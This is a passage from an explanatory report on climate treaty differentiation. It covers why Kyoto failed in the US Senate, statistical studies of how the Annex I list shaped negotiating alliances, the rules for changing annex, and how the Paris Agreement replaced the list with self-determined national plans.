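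Many interviewees thought Europeans had misread the Senate in this way. One German recalled a belief that a determined president could override it. Another explanation had somewhat more support, that Clinton and Vice President Gore had given up on ratification and wanted to look climate-friendly. The American delegation had held out for a return to 1990 emission levels until Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it to be more flexible. It then accepted a 7% cut. Other interviewees called this explanation cynical and pointed out that the administration kept looking for a version the Senate might accept. Few thought Europeans had deliberately preferred a stronger treaty without the United States.

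These interviews took place about ten years after Kyoto, when the people interviewed had reputations to protect. They are more useful for explaining the diplomats' mistake than the Senate's decision. Still, one American said the White House would not submit the treaty unless key developing countries took on commitments, because senators would have rejected it. That supports the view that the exemption alone was enough to prevent ratification.

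The Senate might not have ratified a treaty without the exemption either. In the letter in which he rejected Kyoto, Bush also broke a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants. He could have imposed those limits without any commitment from China. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap American emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, although the agreement requires developing countries to submit climate plans too.

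Bang, Hovi and Sprinz (2012), in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements*, describe a wider pattern in which presidents sign environmental treaties that the United States then fails to ratify. Examples include the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, which both place core duties on developing countries too.

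Together, the later cases make it unlikely that 67 senators would have approved Kyoto even if China and India had accepted modest limits. Byrd and Kerry might have voted for it, but Hagel had given several reasons to vote against it that had nothing to do with China. The later cases are imperfect tests, because senators in 2009 could still complain that China had no binding limit, and American politics had become more divided over climate since 1997.

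### Would developing countries have joined with targets?

Kyoto had 192 parties, but that is weak evidence that the exemption persuaded developing countries to join, because joining required little of most of them and could bring them money from the Clean Development Mechanism. Their refusal in Berlin to accept limits is better evidence, because it came before negotiations on the protocol began. But a refusal can be an opening position, so their response to a softer offer also matters.

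After Kyoto, the Clinton administration proposed voluntary emissions targets to several developing countries, including China. The targets would have been indexed, so permitted emissions would rise with the economy. Hovi and colleagues report that the effort had no immediate success, and an American interviewee said the White House had worked hard at it and failed. Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to take targets, but no large developing country did. Hovi and colleagues interviewed no one from developing countries, so their study cannot show what terms, if any, would have persuaded those countries to accept targets.

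Rajamani notes that differentiation can broaden participation by fitting duties to each country's means, but can also reduce it if the countries with heavier duties become disenchanted. Kyoto's exemption seems to have done both. It probably kept China and India in the negotiations, but it also gave the Senate a reason for refusing to ratify that even supporters of a treaty accepted. The softer arrangement that Byrd described, with modest limits that tightened as countries developed, might have avoided the Senate's objection. But China and India had not agreed to it, and nobody had shown that the Senate would.

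## Did the list of countries make the conflict worse?

Developing countries were already resisting emission limits in 1991, before the climate convention divided countries into lists, so the list did not start the conflict. The list may have made the conflict worse by giving one group of countries a privilege that they wanted to keep and the other group wanted to end. Two statistical studies support this view, although there is no way to observe how the negotiations would have gone without a list.

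### Constructed peer groups

Castro and colleagues call this idea the "constructed peer group" hypothesis. Countries that want similar things form most of the blocs at the climate talks. Members of the Alliance of Small Island States, for example, share a fear of rising seas. The treaty itself, however, created the Annex I and non-Annex I groups. The hypothesis is that countries on the same side of the list will support each other more often than their incomes, emissions and other interests would predict.

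The most concrete reason is that the list gives countries material interests to defend. A country outside Annex I has no emission limit and may receive money, and it risks losing both advantages if it joins Annex I. If one country gives up its exemption, the others can expect pressure to follow, so each has a reason to stop the rest from giving theirs up. Annex I countries, by contrast, have an incentive to end the exemption or loosen their own duties.

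Delegates in the same group may also come to see the problem the same way, because they meet often and learn to trust each other.

Separate meetings can also push positions further apart before the full negotiation begins. Castro and colleagues compare them to primary elections, in which each party picks a candidate who suits its own members rather than the average voter. Suppose six countries disagree about when emission limits should reach developing countries. Three rich ones prefer 2005, 2008 and 2014, and three poor ones prefer 2016, 2022 and 2030. The most moderate country in each group is only two years from the other. But if each group first agrees on its middle position, the full meeting starts with a choice between 2008 and 2022, which are 14 years apart.

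### Who supported whom, 2007 to 2009

To test the hypothesis, Castro and colleagues read reports from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a daily summary of UN environmental talks, covering about 90 days of meetings between December 2007 and December 2009. They recorded each time one country supported another. On 5 June 2008, for example, Japan backed a European proposal for a pilot phase for carbon capture, which they counted as one statement of support for the European Union.

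Some delegations speak far more than others, so raw counts of supportive statements would mislead. In these meetings the EU spoke 540 times and Croatia four times. The researchers therefore divided the number of supportive statements by the number of times the supported country spoke. If Japan had supported 27 of the EU's 540 statements, its score would be 5%. They calculated these scores for 173 countries and coalitions, measuring their support for nine of the most active.

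They then estimated the effect of Annex I membership in two ways. A regression compared all the countries, adjusting for factors such as emissions, population and how often each one spoke. Matching compared each Annex I country only with the five countries outside Annex I whose income, emissions and other characteristics gave them the most similar estimated chance of being on the list.

The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard.

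| Supported country or coalition | Average support (%) | Effect of Annex I membership: regression | Effect of Annex I membership: matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 0.45 | +0.65* | +1.61 |
| United States | 0.42 | +0.36 | +1.27 |
| Russia | 0.55 | +3.97* | +5.39* |
| Small island states | 0.53 | −0.22* | −0.90 |
| African Group | 0.60 | −0.32* | −1.17* |
| Tuvalu | 0.44 | −0.21* | −0.98* |
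| China | 0.95 | −0.54* | −1.43 |
| India | 0.70 | −0.50* | −2.89* |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.63 | −0.18 | −1.79* |

Every estimate has the sign the hypothesis predicts. Annex I countries gave more support to the three Annex I members at the top and less to everyone else. The effects look small because most countries rarely reacted to anyone, but half a percentage point is large compared with average support for India, which was only 0.7%. The estimate for Russia is large but fragile, since only 20 of the 155 countries and coalitions in that regression ever supported Russia.

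Matching allows a fairer comparison, but it left only seven or eight Annex I countries because the others had no close counterpart outside the list. It also could not adjust for how often a country spoke, which mattered in every regression.

These figures come from the 2012 working paper. In the version published in 2014, Castro and colleagues again concluded that the split had widened the divide between developing and industrialised countries. They had added in the working paper that the consequences did not appear to have been disastrous. The working paper's data could not show which of the three reasons applied.

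### Support and opposition, 1995 to 2013

Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, tried to separate the material reason from the social one. They extended the record to cover 1995 to 2013 and counted opposition as well as support. On 3 November 1999, for instance, the EU suggested increasing global participation after Kyoto's first commitment period. China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. Castro and Kammerer recorded this as China and India opposing the EU and agreeing with each other.

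They collected 62,097 such events and had complete data for 58,461. About five in six were cooperative. They estimated the chance that an event would be cooperative, given which countries took part and what it was about. They adjusted for each country's income, emissions, population, democracy, vulnerability to climate change, forests and income from fossil fuels, and for trade, aid and shared coalitions between the two countries. They also adjusted for past behaviour, because countries tend to return support and to side with the friends of their friends.

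Cooperation was 7 to 27 per cent more likely between two countries on the same side of the list than between countries on opposite sides, depending on the group and topic. The effect was larger on average for non-Annex I countries, although they vary much more than Annex I countries, from Qatar to Liberia.

The gap was widest on mitigation (cutting emissions), where non-Annex I countries had their exemption. The study's coefficients can be used to compare the odds of cooperation, meaning the number of cooperative exchanges for each hostile one. On mitigation, the odds were about 12 times as high between two non-Annex I countries as between countries on opposite sides. On other topics, they were about 2.4 times as high. Between two Annex I countries, the odds were about 2.2 times as high on mitigation and 1.6 times as high on other topics. Comparing odds exaggerates the difference in probability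 when most exchanges are friendly, but the contrast between the two groups is still large.

Annex I countries had less to unite them on mitigation. The EU wanted binding targets, while the United States led countries that wanted to abolish them or extend them to large developing countries. Castro and Kammerer infer that countries unite more when they are defending a privilege than when they resent a duty.

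They reasoned that if shared identity had caused the effect, the effect should have grown as delegates spent more years together. Instead, cooperation rose and fell with the negotiating calendar, peaking in 2005, when the Kyoto Protocol took effect, and in 2009 and 2010. They therefore think incentives explain the effect better than identity does.

This evidence against the identity explanation is weaker than the evidence for the incentive explanation. The G77 was three decades old by 1995, so its members could already have formed a common identity, leaving little growth to detect.

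### What the statistics cannot rule out

Castro and Kammerer acknowledge that nobody can run the ideal test, which would compare the real negotiations with the same negotiations without a list. They also cannot compare behaviour before and after the list, because their records begin three years after governments wrote it. They have to rely on the overlap between the two groups. Some countries outside Annex I are richer or emit more than some inside it, so they can try to separate the effect of membership from the effects of wealth and emissions.

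This works only if they have measured everything else that matters, so they tested how strong a missing factor would have to be to overturn their results. To make the effect of shared non-Annex I membership statistically insignificant, it would have to explain about 12% of the remaining variation in both that membership and cooperation. For Annex I, the figure is about 8%. A factor five times as influential as belonging to the same negotiating coalition would not have been enough. The test is reassuring, but it cannot rule out such a factor.

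Expected growth is one possible alternative explanation. The study adjusts for a country's income and emissions in a given year, but not for how much more energy its government expects to need. In 1995 China and India were poor and planned to burn far more coal, so they would have had good reason to resist limits together even if the convention had not included a list of countries. If countries were simply defending their growth, one would also expect a stronger effect on mitigation.

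The G77 has nearly the same members as the non-Annex I group, so Castro and Kammerer left it out of their main measure of shared coalitions. When they included it, the non-Annex I effect on topics other than mitigation fell by about a third but did not disappear. Even so, the effect of the bloc that the treaty created can hardly be separated statistically from that of the older G77.

Both studies also depend on what delegates said in meetings open to observers. Governments make many of the important decisions in closed meetings, where the *Bulletin* does not attribute statements to particular countries. A delegate might defend the exemption forcefully in public and be more flexible in private, which would make the divide look deeper than it was.

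### Why countries could not move

A list does less harm if countries can leave it easily. The convention allowed changes, but slowly. Under Articles 15 and 16, a government had to propose an amendment, and the secretariat had to circulate it at least six months before the meeting that would consider it. The parties had to seek consensus first, and could approve the amendment by a three-quarters majority of those voting only if that failed. The amendment then took effect after another six months, except for parties that objected in writing.

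The Kyoto Protocol made it harder for a country to take on an emission target. The targets were in a separate list, Annex B. Changing that list required the written consent of the country concerned, approval at a meeting, and then formal acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties. With 192 parties, that meant 144 governments, many of which had no particular interest in the matter.

*The road less travelled* (Depledge, 2009) examines countries that tried to change annex. It attributes their mixed results to demanding procedures, contentious politics and worries about the effect on emissions, in combinations that varied from case to case.

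Argentina announced in 1998 that it wanted a voluntary emission target. Neither treaty let a country outside Annex I set one. As Castro and Kammerer explain, Argentina would have had to join Annex I, which might have affected the development aid it received. Other developing countries also fiercely opposed the offer, fearing it would set a precedent, and Argentina never received a target.

Kazakhstan made a similar offer in the same year and met the same opposition, but it kept trying. In 2001 the parties agreed as a compromise that Kazakhstan would count as an Annex I country under the Kyoto Protocol once it ratified, but would remain a non-Annex I country under the convention. It ratified in 2009, after the first commitment period had begun, and had no target for that period.

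**Belarus** was in Annex I from the start, so it had no exemption to give up. But it had not yet joined the convention when governments negotiated the Kyoto targets in 1997, and they set no target for it. It later asked for one, and in 2006 the parties approved a target of 8% below 1990 emissions. Too few governments formally accepted the change for it to take effect in the first period, partly because the target, like Russia's, would have given Belarus spare allowances to sell without any new cuts.

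Turkey wanted to move from heavier duties to lighter ones. It first sought to leave both annexes. The 2001 decision removed it only from Annex II, but recognised that its "special circumstances" set it apart from other Annex I countries, and it joined the convention in 2004. Cerit Mazlum (2017) writes in *Turkey and post-Paris climate change politics* that Turkey still negotiated alone, outside any negotiating group, and doubts that the special status had much political value after the Paris Agreement. Turkey asked again in 2018 to leave Annex I, without success, and did not ratify the Paris Agreement until 2021.

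Some countries did move into Annex I, but the rules worked best when the move changed very little. Malta joined in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013. Both were already in the EU and subject to its climate laws, so they gave up little, and other developing countries had less reason to see their moves as a precedent.

Depledge argued for relaxing the rules on Annex B so that new countries could take targets. The Belarusian case shows the risk that an easier procedure could also admit targets that required no effort. A better test of ambition would have addressed that problem more directly than requiring 144 acceptances, which delayed both strict and lenient targets.

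### A treaty system that stopped learning

In *The Opposite of Learning*, Depledge (2006) says the climate talks suffered from "ossification", meaning that negotiators could no longer absorb new information, exchange ideas freely or build trust. She names the institutionalised divide between rich and poor countries as one cause. Others include the complexity of the talks, demanding decision rules, deliberate obstruction, the absence of the United States from Kyoto and poor implementation.

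*Averting Ossification in MEAs* (Depledge, 2006), an article on multilateral environmental agreements, reports that formal discussion of new commitments for developing countries had become almost taboo. Delegates postponed action on emissions from aviation and shipping at session after session. They held some agenda items "in abeyance", neither discussing them nor removing them. A few oil-exporting countries gained from these delays. Most decisions needed consensus, so a small number of objectors could delay them.

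The article also suggests that long-serving negotiators may come to care more about smooth procedure than results, and that most delegates come from environment ministries even though economic ministries control most of the policies. Later rounds are harder in any case, because the first agreements settle the easier questions and use vague language to put off the rest, as the convention did on who should pay and why.

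These causes make it hard to blame the list for everything that went wrong. Depledge finds similar stagnation in talks on whaling and forests, where countries are divided even without a list like Annex I. In the whaling talks they disagree over whether to hunt whales at all, and in the forest talks over whether to have a binding treaty.

She does not think the paralysis was total, because negotiators were learning from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). During the Kyoto talks, the term "joint implementation" was so controversial that delegates could not discuss the ideas behind it. They made progress once they dealt with many of the same issues under the CDM's name. "Annex I" had also become a loaded term, but changing it would have been harder because legal duties and money depended on it.

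### Would the parties have divided anyway?

The main rival explanation is that countries disagreed because they had different interests in growth and faced different costs. A government that planned to build coal plants for people without electricity would have opposed strict limits even without a list. The positions China and India took in 1991 fit this account, as does the quarrel over targets among Annex I members, which were all on the same side of the list.

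Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen further support it in *Institutional Roots of International Alliances*. They collected 959 speeches that 169 countries gave at the annual climate conferences between 2010 and 2016. They scored how similar each pair of countries' speeches were, using software that represents words by the contexts in which they appear. They expected countries with similar economies to give more similar speeches, however the treaty classified them.

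Pairs of Annex I countries gave speeches that were 0.62 standard deviations more similar, or 0.35 after adjusting for income, distance, voting at the UN and other differences. For pairs of non-Annex I countries, the figure was 0.13, and the same adjustments reduced it to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller groups with more similar economies, such as the least developed countries, were more consistent. This suggests that common interests united groups more than a shared place on the list did.

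The result seems to contradict Castro and Kammerer, who found the stronger effect among non-Annex I countries, but the two studies measured different things. Governments use conference speeches to talk about whatever they care about, and Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia care about different aspects of climate change. They may still support each other when someone proposes ending their shared exemption. The studies also cover different periods, and most of the speeches date from years when governments were already moving away from the list. Genovese and colleagues themselves regard the old divide as a lasting obstacle to cooperation.

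The interest-based account explains the cases of Argentina and Kazakhstan less well. A limit on Argentina's emissions would have cost other developing countries nothing directly, and might have helped their exporters. Those countries objected because one country's departure would have weakened the exemption for the rest. They had that motive because the treaty grouped them together. The list also gave rich exempt countries such as Singapore a reason to defend an exemption that their incomes did not justify.

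Different interests probably caused the basic conflict and the list made it harder to settle, though how much harder is uncertain. The two countries that made offers in 1998 had modest emissions, and China and India might have kept refusing even if those two had received targets.

The remedy depends on how the list made the conflict worse. Castro and colleagues suggest that if delegates had grown apart, mixed groups could help, like the existing one in which Switzerland and Liechtenstein negotiated with Mexico and South Korea. If the cause was instead the privilege tied to a fixed list, they recommend automatic graduation, which the convention lacked. Castro and Kammerer's findings favour this second approach. Automatic graduation would give a poor country less reason to help a rich one stay exempt, since the rich one's graduation would not bring its own any closer. The conflict would still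 continue, because countries close to the threshold would try to raise it.

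## How did the Paris Agreement replace the list?

The Annex I list is still in the 1992 convention, but between 2007 and 2015 governments negotiated a new treaty, the Paris Agreement, that does not use it. Each country now writes its own climate plan. The distinction between developed and developing countries is strong in the rules on finance, weaker in those on reporting and weakest in those on emissions.

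### From Bali to Lima

By the end of 2007 the climate talks ran on two tracks. One dealt with further Kyoto targets for Annex I countries. Governments opened the other in Bali under the convention itself, so it included the United States.

The UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan* put the two groups in separate paragraphs. Developed countries were to consider "commitments or actions", including numerical limits on emissions, and to make their efforts comparable. Developing countries were to consider only "actions", supported by technology, money and training. This went further than the Berlin Mandate, which had ruled out anything new for developing countries. The paragraph on emission limits also referred to "developed country Parties" instead of Annex I, but the chair of the talks still alternated each year between Annex I and non-Annex I countries.

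The paragraph on developing countries ended with the words "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". This phrase could apply to developing countries' actions, the support they received, or both. An American could conclude that China had to let others check its emission cuts, while a Chinese delegate could conclude that donors had to let others check their payments.

Two years later, heads of government met in Copenhagen. Under the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), Annex I countries would enter emission targets for 2020 in one appendix, and other countries would enter "mitigation actions" in a second. Both appendices were blank, and governments had until 31 January 2010 to fill in their own rows. The list still determined which appendix a country used, but governments did not negotiate the targets as they had in Kyoto.

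Several countries objected to the Copenhagen Accord, so the conference only took note of it, but governments adopted much of its content in Cancún in 2010. Maljean-Dubois (2016), in an article also called *The Paris Agreement*, credits Cancún with promoting self-differentiation, in which each state sets its own level of effort instead of being assigned one. Self-differentiation seems to have begun a year earlier, with the accord's blank tables.

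In Durban in December 2011, governments opened negotiations on a treaty to be finished by 2015 and take effect in 2020. The UNFCCC decision describes it as "applicable to all Parties" and does not mention CBDR. Meena Raman of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, reports in *Major clash of paradigms in launch of new climate talks* that on the last night the European Union wanted a legally binding treaty, while India wanted to keep the weaker option of a "legal outcome". India's environment minister, Jayanti Natarajan, told the meeting that she could not write a blank cheque and sign away the livelihoods of the poor.

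One witness, whom Raman does not name, said India offered to give up its option if the text mentioned equity and CBDR. The EU was willing, but the chief American negotiator, Todd Stern, replied that this would "never fly". The delegates settled on a Brazilian phrase about legal form and left the principle out.

Observers disagreed about what the omission of CBDR meant. C2ES (2011), an American think tank, thought the omission effectively discarded Kyoto's stark division between developed and developing countries. Several lawyers and senior negotiators told Raman that the principle still applied, because the new treaty would be "under the Convention" and so subject to its principles. Developed countries had been willing to mention CBDR only if the text also said it must be read in light of contemporary economic realities. Many developing countries thought this would amount to amending the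 Convention.

The principle returned in 2014 with a milder qualification. That November, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced targets for their countries, which together produced more than a third of the world's emissions. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET*, the United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and it would get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. Their joint statement referred to CBDR "in light of different national circumstances". A month later in Lima, governments adopted the same words.

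The Lima phrase applied to every country, whereas at Bali differences in national circumstances had mattered only for comparing developed countries with one another. The phrase helped both presidents, since China kept the principle and the United States could argue that China's duties should grow as its circumstances changed.

In a second joint statement in September 2015 (printed by the American Presidency Project), the two presidents agreed to differentiate "in a manner appropriate to each individual element" of the treaty. Negotiators could then settle emissions, finance and reporting separately instead of looking for a single dividing line.

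### What the provisions require

Governments adopted the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* on 12 December 2015. Article 2.2 provides that it "will be implemented to reflect equity" and common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), in the light of different national circumstances. Many developing countries had wanted the wording "shall be implemented on the basis of". Developed countries preferred a statement that the agreement "reflects" the principle, which would have implied that CBDR now meant whatever governments had agreed in Paris. The compromise creates an expectation about how parties will carry out the agreement, and developing countries can still argue that the principle requires more than the text does.

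Under Article 4.2, each party must prepare, submit and maintain a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan that it writes itself and renews every five years. It must also take domestic measures to limit emissions "with the aim of achieving" the plan's objectives. These are obligations of conduct, meaning that a party must try to achieve its plan but does not break the treaty if it falls short. The EU and the small island states wanted countries to be legally bound to achieve their plans, but the United States, China and India refused.

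Article 4.3 adds that each new plan "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". In treaty language, "will" signals a strong expectation, while "shall" creates a duty. Nobody is assigned to decide whether a plan meets the standard, so in practice each government judges its own.

Article 4.4 is the mitigation rule closest to the old division between developed and developing countries. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" by adopting economy-wide absolute targets, which are commitments to cut total national emissions by a stated percentage from a base year. Developing countries should keep strengthening their efforts and are "encouraged" to move towards economy-wide targets over time. Article 4.6 gives the least developed countries and small island states even more flexibility by allowing them to submit strategies and actions suited to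 their special circumstances.

Under Article 4.5, support "shall be provided" to developing countries to implement Article 4. The article names no provider because developed countries wanted richer developing countries to pay too.

The finance articles are much closer to the 1992 convention. Under Article 9.1, developed countries "shall provide" money for both cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. The United States could accept this binding duty because it was worded as a continuation of existing obligations. Article 9.2, which is new, encourages "other Parties" to give support voluntarily. Earlier drafts referred to countries "in a position" to pay, but many developing countries resisted this because they feared that others would judge who was in that position and put pressure on them. Under Article 9.3, developed countries should continue to take the lead in raising money, as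 part of a global effort.

Article 13 sets up a single reporting system for all parties. Each party must submit an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track its plan, and experts review both. Developing countries get flexibility only if they "need it in the light of their capacities", a phrase taken almost unchanged from the second American and Chinese statement. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China and India, argued for two separate systems until the end of the conference.

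| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a climate plan | Shall | Shall |
| Adopt an economy-wide absolute target | Should | Encouraged to move towards an economy-wide target over time |
| Provide finance | Shall | Encouraged, voluntarily |
| Report emissions and progress | Shall | Shall, with flexibility for those that need it |
| Report support given | Shall | Should |
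| Report support needed and received | Not applicable | Should |

The annexes assigned these duties together, but the Paris Agreement separates them. A country can now report as developed countries do without having to pay as they do, which removes part of what had kept countries from changing annex.

### One word in Article 4.4

The French hosts presented the final text for delegates to accept or reject as a whole. Article 4.4 of that text said that developed countries "shall" have economy-wide targets, but only that developing countries "should" strengthen their efforts.

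American negotiators could not accept "shall" because a treaty duty to have a national emission target might have sent the whole agreement to the Senate. President Obama did not expect two-thirds of the Senate to approve a climate treaty, so he planned to join by executive agreement, which a president can conclude without a Senate vote. He could probably do this only if existing American law allowed the government to carry out the agreement, and no American law set a national emission target.

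The Like-Minded Developing Countries threatened to reopen other compromises if "shall" was changed. After hurried talks in the hall and among senior officials outside it, the secretariat announced that "shall" had been a typographical error and replaced it with "should".

The correction did little to reduce immediate effort, since developed countries had already offered such targets, but it removed the only binding difference between the two groups on emissions. The Senate had resisted Kyoto mainly because it exempted developing countries, and that resistance also helped to remove a binding duty from developed ones. Joining by executive action did not make American membership secure, and the United States later withdrew twice.

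### Plans that countries write for themselves

Governments had begun writing their plans before Paris. At Warsaw in 2013 they invited every country to prepare one, and at Lima a year later they disagreed about what the plans should contain. Canada and the United States wanted them to cover only emissions, while Brazil and the least developed countries wanted to include other subjects. South Africa proposed that the UN secretariat assess plans in advance, which China, India and Jordan opposed. The resulting guidance listed information that a plan "may include, as appropriate", such as an explanation of why the country considered its plan fair and ambitious.

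With so little guidance, countries chose different kinds of target. Some set absolute targets, which limit total emissions. Others set intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of economic output, so total emissions can grow. If an economy triples while its emissions per dollar fall by 60%, its emissions rise by 20%. Others promised a cut below "business as usual", the level they would otherwise expect to reach. A government can make that kind of promise easier to keep by forecasting high emissions.

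Many developing countries also made part of their plan conditional on support. Suppose a country expects to emit 100 million tonnes in 2030. It promises to hold emissions to 90 million tonnes by its own means, and to 70 million if it receives $5 billion. Its plan would then cut emissions by either 10 or 30 million tonnes, depending on whether other governments provide the money. Article 4.7 of the 1992 convention had already linked developing countries' efforts to support from developed ones, but only in general terms. A conditional plan lets a country specify the support it wants, sometimes including the amount of money.

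Mbeva and Pauw (2016), in *Self-Differentiation of Countries' Responsibilities*, studied the 159 plans that governments submitted before the Paris Agreement was adopted. They found that developing countries, especially the poorest countries and small islands, often made action conditional on receiving money. Annex I countries hardly mentioned money in their plans, so there were many requests for it and almost no offers.

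Mbeva and Pauw also examined how governments argued that their plans were fair. They divided the plans into three groups: 15 from Annex I parties (counting the EU as one), 79 from least developed countries and small island states, and 65 from the remaining "middle countries", including China, India and Brazil. About 94% of the plans had a section on fairness or equity, but the American and Chinese plans did not.

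The arguments differed by group. Annex I countries stressed how expensive further cuts would be, since they had often made the cheapest ones already. Middle countries were the most likely to cite their emissions per head (47%, compared with 30% of Annex I parties). Almost 70% of the poorest countries and small islands pointed to their low total emissions, and many stressed their lack of money. Governments mostly chose the measure that favored them, as one would expect when nobody else sets the criteria.

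Over half the plans in every group did not mention historical responsibility, although developing countries had relied on it in Berlin. A third of Annex I parties gave a figure for their past emissions. All of them except Canada had low totals by Annex I standards, including Monaco and New Zealand. Only 17% of middle countries gave a figure, and Mbeva and Pauw noted that several with fast-growing emissions, including China, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, did not.

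They suggested that the idea might matter less in future talks because these countries' own past emissions were growing. This is plausible, but a government can leave an argument out of its plan and still use it in negotiations. The International Court of Justice's ruling has also since revived this argument.

Few governments gave evidence that an outsider could check. Mbeva and Pauw cite a UN Environment Programme review in which 80 plans offered only general statements or principles and no measure of fairness. Only eight used methods that outside experts had developed.

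Outside groups assessed the national plans themselves, and their results depended heavily on the method. A coalition of civil society groups gave equal weight to past emissions and to national income above what basic living standards require, and concluded that developed countries' plans fell well short of their fair shares. The Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates national plans, put both China and the EU in its "medium" category, with China slightly ahead. It rated Bhutan's plan the most ambitious and Russia's and South Africa's inadequate. Mbeva and Pauw doubt that governments could agree on any such method, because the countries that fared badly under its assumptions would reject it.

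### Did Paris really abandon the division?

The American lawyer Daniel Bodansky wrote that the agreement "completely abandons the Annex I/non-Annex I bifurcation" and that most of its commitments apply to all parties. The economist Stephen Howes, who quotes him in Devpolicy's *How undifferentiated is the Paris Agreement?* (2016), thinks this understates how much differentiation survived. Howes counted 15 references to developed countries in the agreement and 56 to developing ones, compared with 39 references to developing or non-Annex I countries in the Copenhagen Accord.

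Counting words is a crude test, because a clause that offers training to developing countries counts as much as one that excuses them from a duty. Howes has two better arguments. One concerns reporting. A decision accompanying the agreement allows visits by foreign reviewers to be optional for developing countries, while they are a standard part of the checks on developed countries. He thought this gave developing countries grounds to demand much looser rules when governments worked out the details.

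Howes also argues that the agreement does not define a developed country, so nothing stops a rich country from calling itself a developing one indefinitely. South Korea, Mexico and Singapore did not offer absolute targets in 2015, and he infers that other governments accepted them as developing countries. This does not quite follow, because Article 4.4 only recommends that developed countries set absolute targets, and a developed country could ignore it. But he is right that the agreement has no rule for when a country stops being a developing one.

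Voigt and Ferreira, who negotiated in Paris for Norway and Brazil respectively, draw a distinction in *‘Dynamic Differentiation’* (2016) that helps settle part of this dispute. They call a rule "binary" if it gives one group a duty and exempts the other, and "bifurcated" if it gives each group a different duty. Kyoto's emission targets were binary. Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement is bifurcated because it sets different expectations for the two groups. Article 9 is still nearly binary, since developed countries must pay and others may choose to. Bodansky's description therefore fits the emission rules best, and Howes's fits the finance rules.

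Voigt and Ferreira think the most important change is the requirement that every plan improve on the last. They interpret "highest possible ambition" as a duty of care, under which each government must do all that its responsibility and capabilities allow. This would be a demanding form of differentiation, because a country's duty would grow with its means without anyone having to amend a list. But their reading is generous, because the treaty sentence uses "will" rather than "shall" and leaves each government to assess itself.

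Dingwerth (2023) argues in *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* that the earlier system was more flexible than its reputation suggests. The 1992 convention lists nine kinds of developing country with special needs, from small islands to economies that depend on fossil fuels. It defines none of them, so countries could declare that they belonged. Kyoto's targets ranged from an 8% cut for the European Community to a 10% increase for Iceland. Once governments had tailored targets to developed countries such as Australia and Norway, it became harder to justify treating developing countries as different as Singapore and Botswana alike.

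Iceland won a further exception. It argued that one new factory could noticeably raise the emissions of such a small economy. In 1998 it proposed excluding large industrial projects from its total if they followed the best environmental practice. Only countries that had produced less than 0.05% of Annex I emissions in 1990 would qualify. Canada and the EU worried that the exception might reopen targets or attract industry to Iceland. Governments accepted the idea in 2001 but capped the exempt emissions at 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Only Iceland and Monaco said they would use it.

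Dingwerth concludes that such cases, along with the recognition of Turkey's "special circumstances" in the same year, made it normal to treat countries individually and so prepared the way for Paris. The evidence supports a gradual change in how countries were treated, but it explains less about the change in who had to act. Iceland and Turkey were both in Annex I and wanted lighter treatment, and neither case gave a developing country a new duty on emissions. That step came with the actions that developing countries agreed to discuss at Bali and pledged after Copenhagen.

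### Participation and effort

Countries joined quickly under the new design. Governments kept Kyoto's thresholds for entry into force, 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but now counted the whole world's emissions. The agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, whereas Kyoto took more than seven years. When the United States left for the second time in January 2026, 194 parties remained.

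The Paris plans also covered more of the world's emissions than Kyoto's targets had. By October 2015, the 147 parties that had submitted plans produced 86% of global emissions, while Kyoto's targets had covered 18% in their first period. The figures are not directly comparable, because Kyoto's targets were binding limits and many of the Paris plans allowed emissions to grow. But China and India, which had refused any limit in Berlin, now had plans that other countries could examine and criticise.

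The plans were not ambitious enough to meet the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. At the end of 2015, the Climate Action Tracker estimated that existing policies would lead to 3.6°C of warming by 2100, or about 2.7°C if countries carried out every plan and continued with similar effort after 2030. By late 2025, UN estimates had fallen to 2.8°C under existing policies and 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out their plans. The lower figure includes conditional promises. Some of the improvement is due to better estimation methods and cheaper clean energy, so the agreement does not account for all of it.

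In return for wide participation, governments gave up negotiating how to share the work. The Kyoto Protocol had set a total for Annex I countries and divided it among them. Under the Paris Agreement, no one divided up the cuts needed to stay below 2°C, so the national plans could add up to too little even if every government kept its promises. Self-differentiation also lets a country reflect its capabilities and circumstances in its plan, but little in the process holds it responsible for past emissions.

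Governments gave up binding results as well, and Article 15 requires the committee that oversees compliance to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". They lost less by this than it seems, because Kyoto's binding targets had not stopped Canada from withdrawing or constrained Russia's emissions. But even the binding duty to submit a plan on time has proved hard to enforce. The third round of plans was due in February 2025, and only about a third of parties had submitted theirs by the end of September.

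The main check on weak plans is the "global stocktake", a review that governments hold every five years and first completed in 2023. Article 14 requires the review to consider equity as well as science. African countries had sought the equity requirement to bring past emissions and development needs back into the discussion. But the stocktake assesses only collective progress, so each government can accept that the world's plans are inadequate and conclude that the others should do more.

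## Who counts as a developed country now?

Governments deliberately left definitions of developed and developing countries out of the Paris Agreement. Developed countries refused another treaty that assigned duties according to a list of countries, while developing countries, especially the large emitters, wanted to keep the position that the 1992 lists had given them. In Rajamani's account, negotiators avoided the problem by including no annexes and not mentioning the old ones, which let each country decide whether it was developed or developing.

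The phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" was also useful because each side could read it its own way. The United States could expect China's duties to grow, while China and India could argue that the phrase changed nothing, because a country's "respective capabilities" had always varied over time. A definition that settled the question would have made one side the obvious loser.

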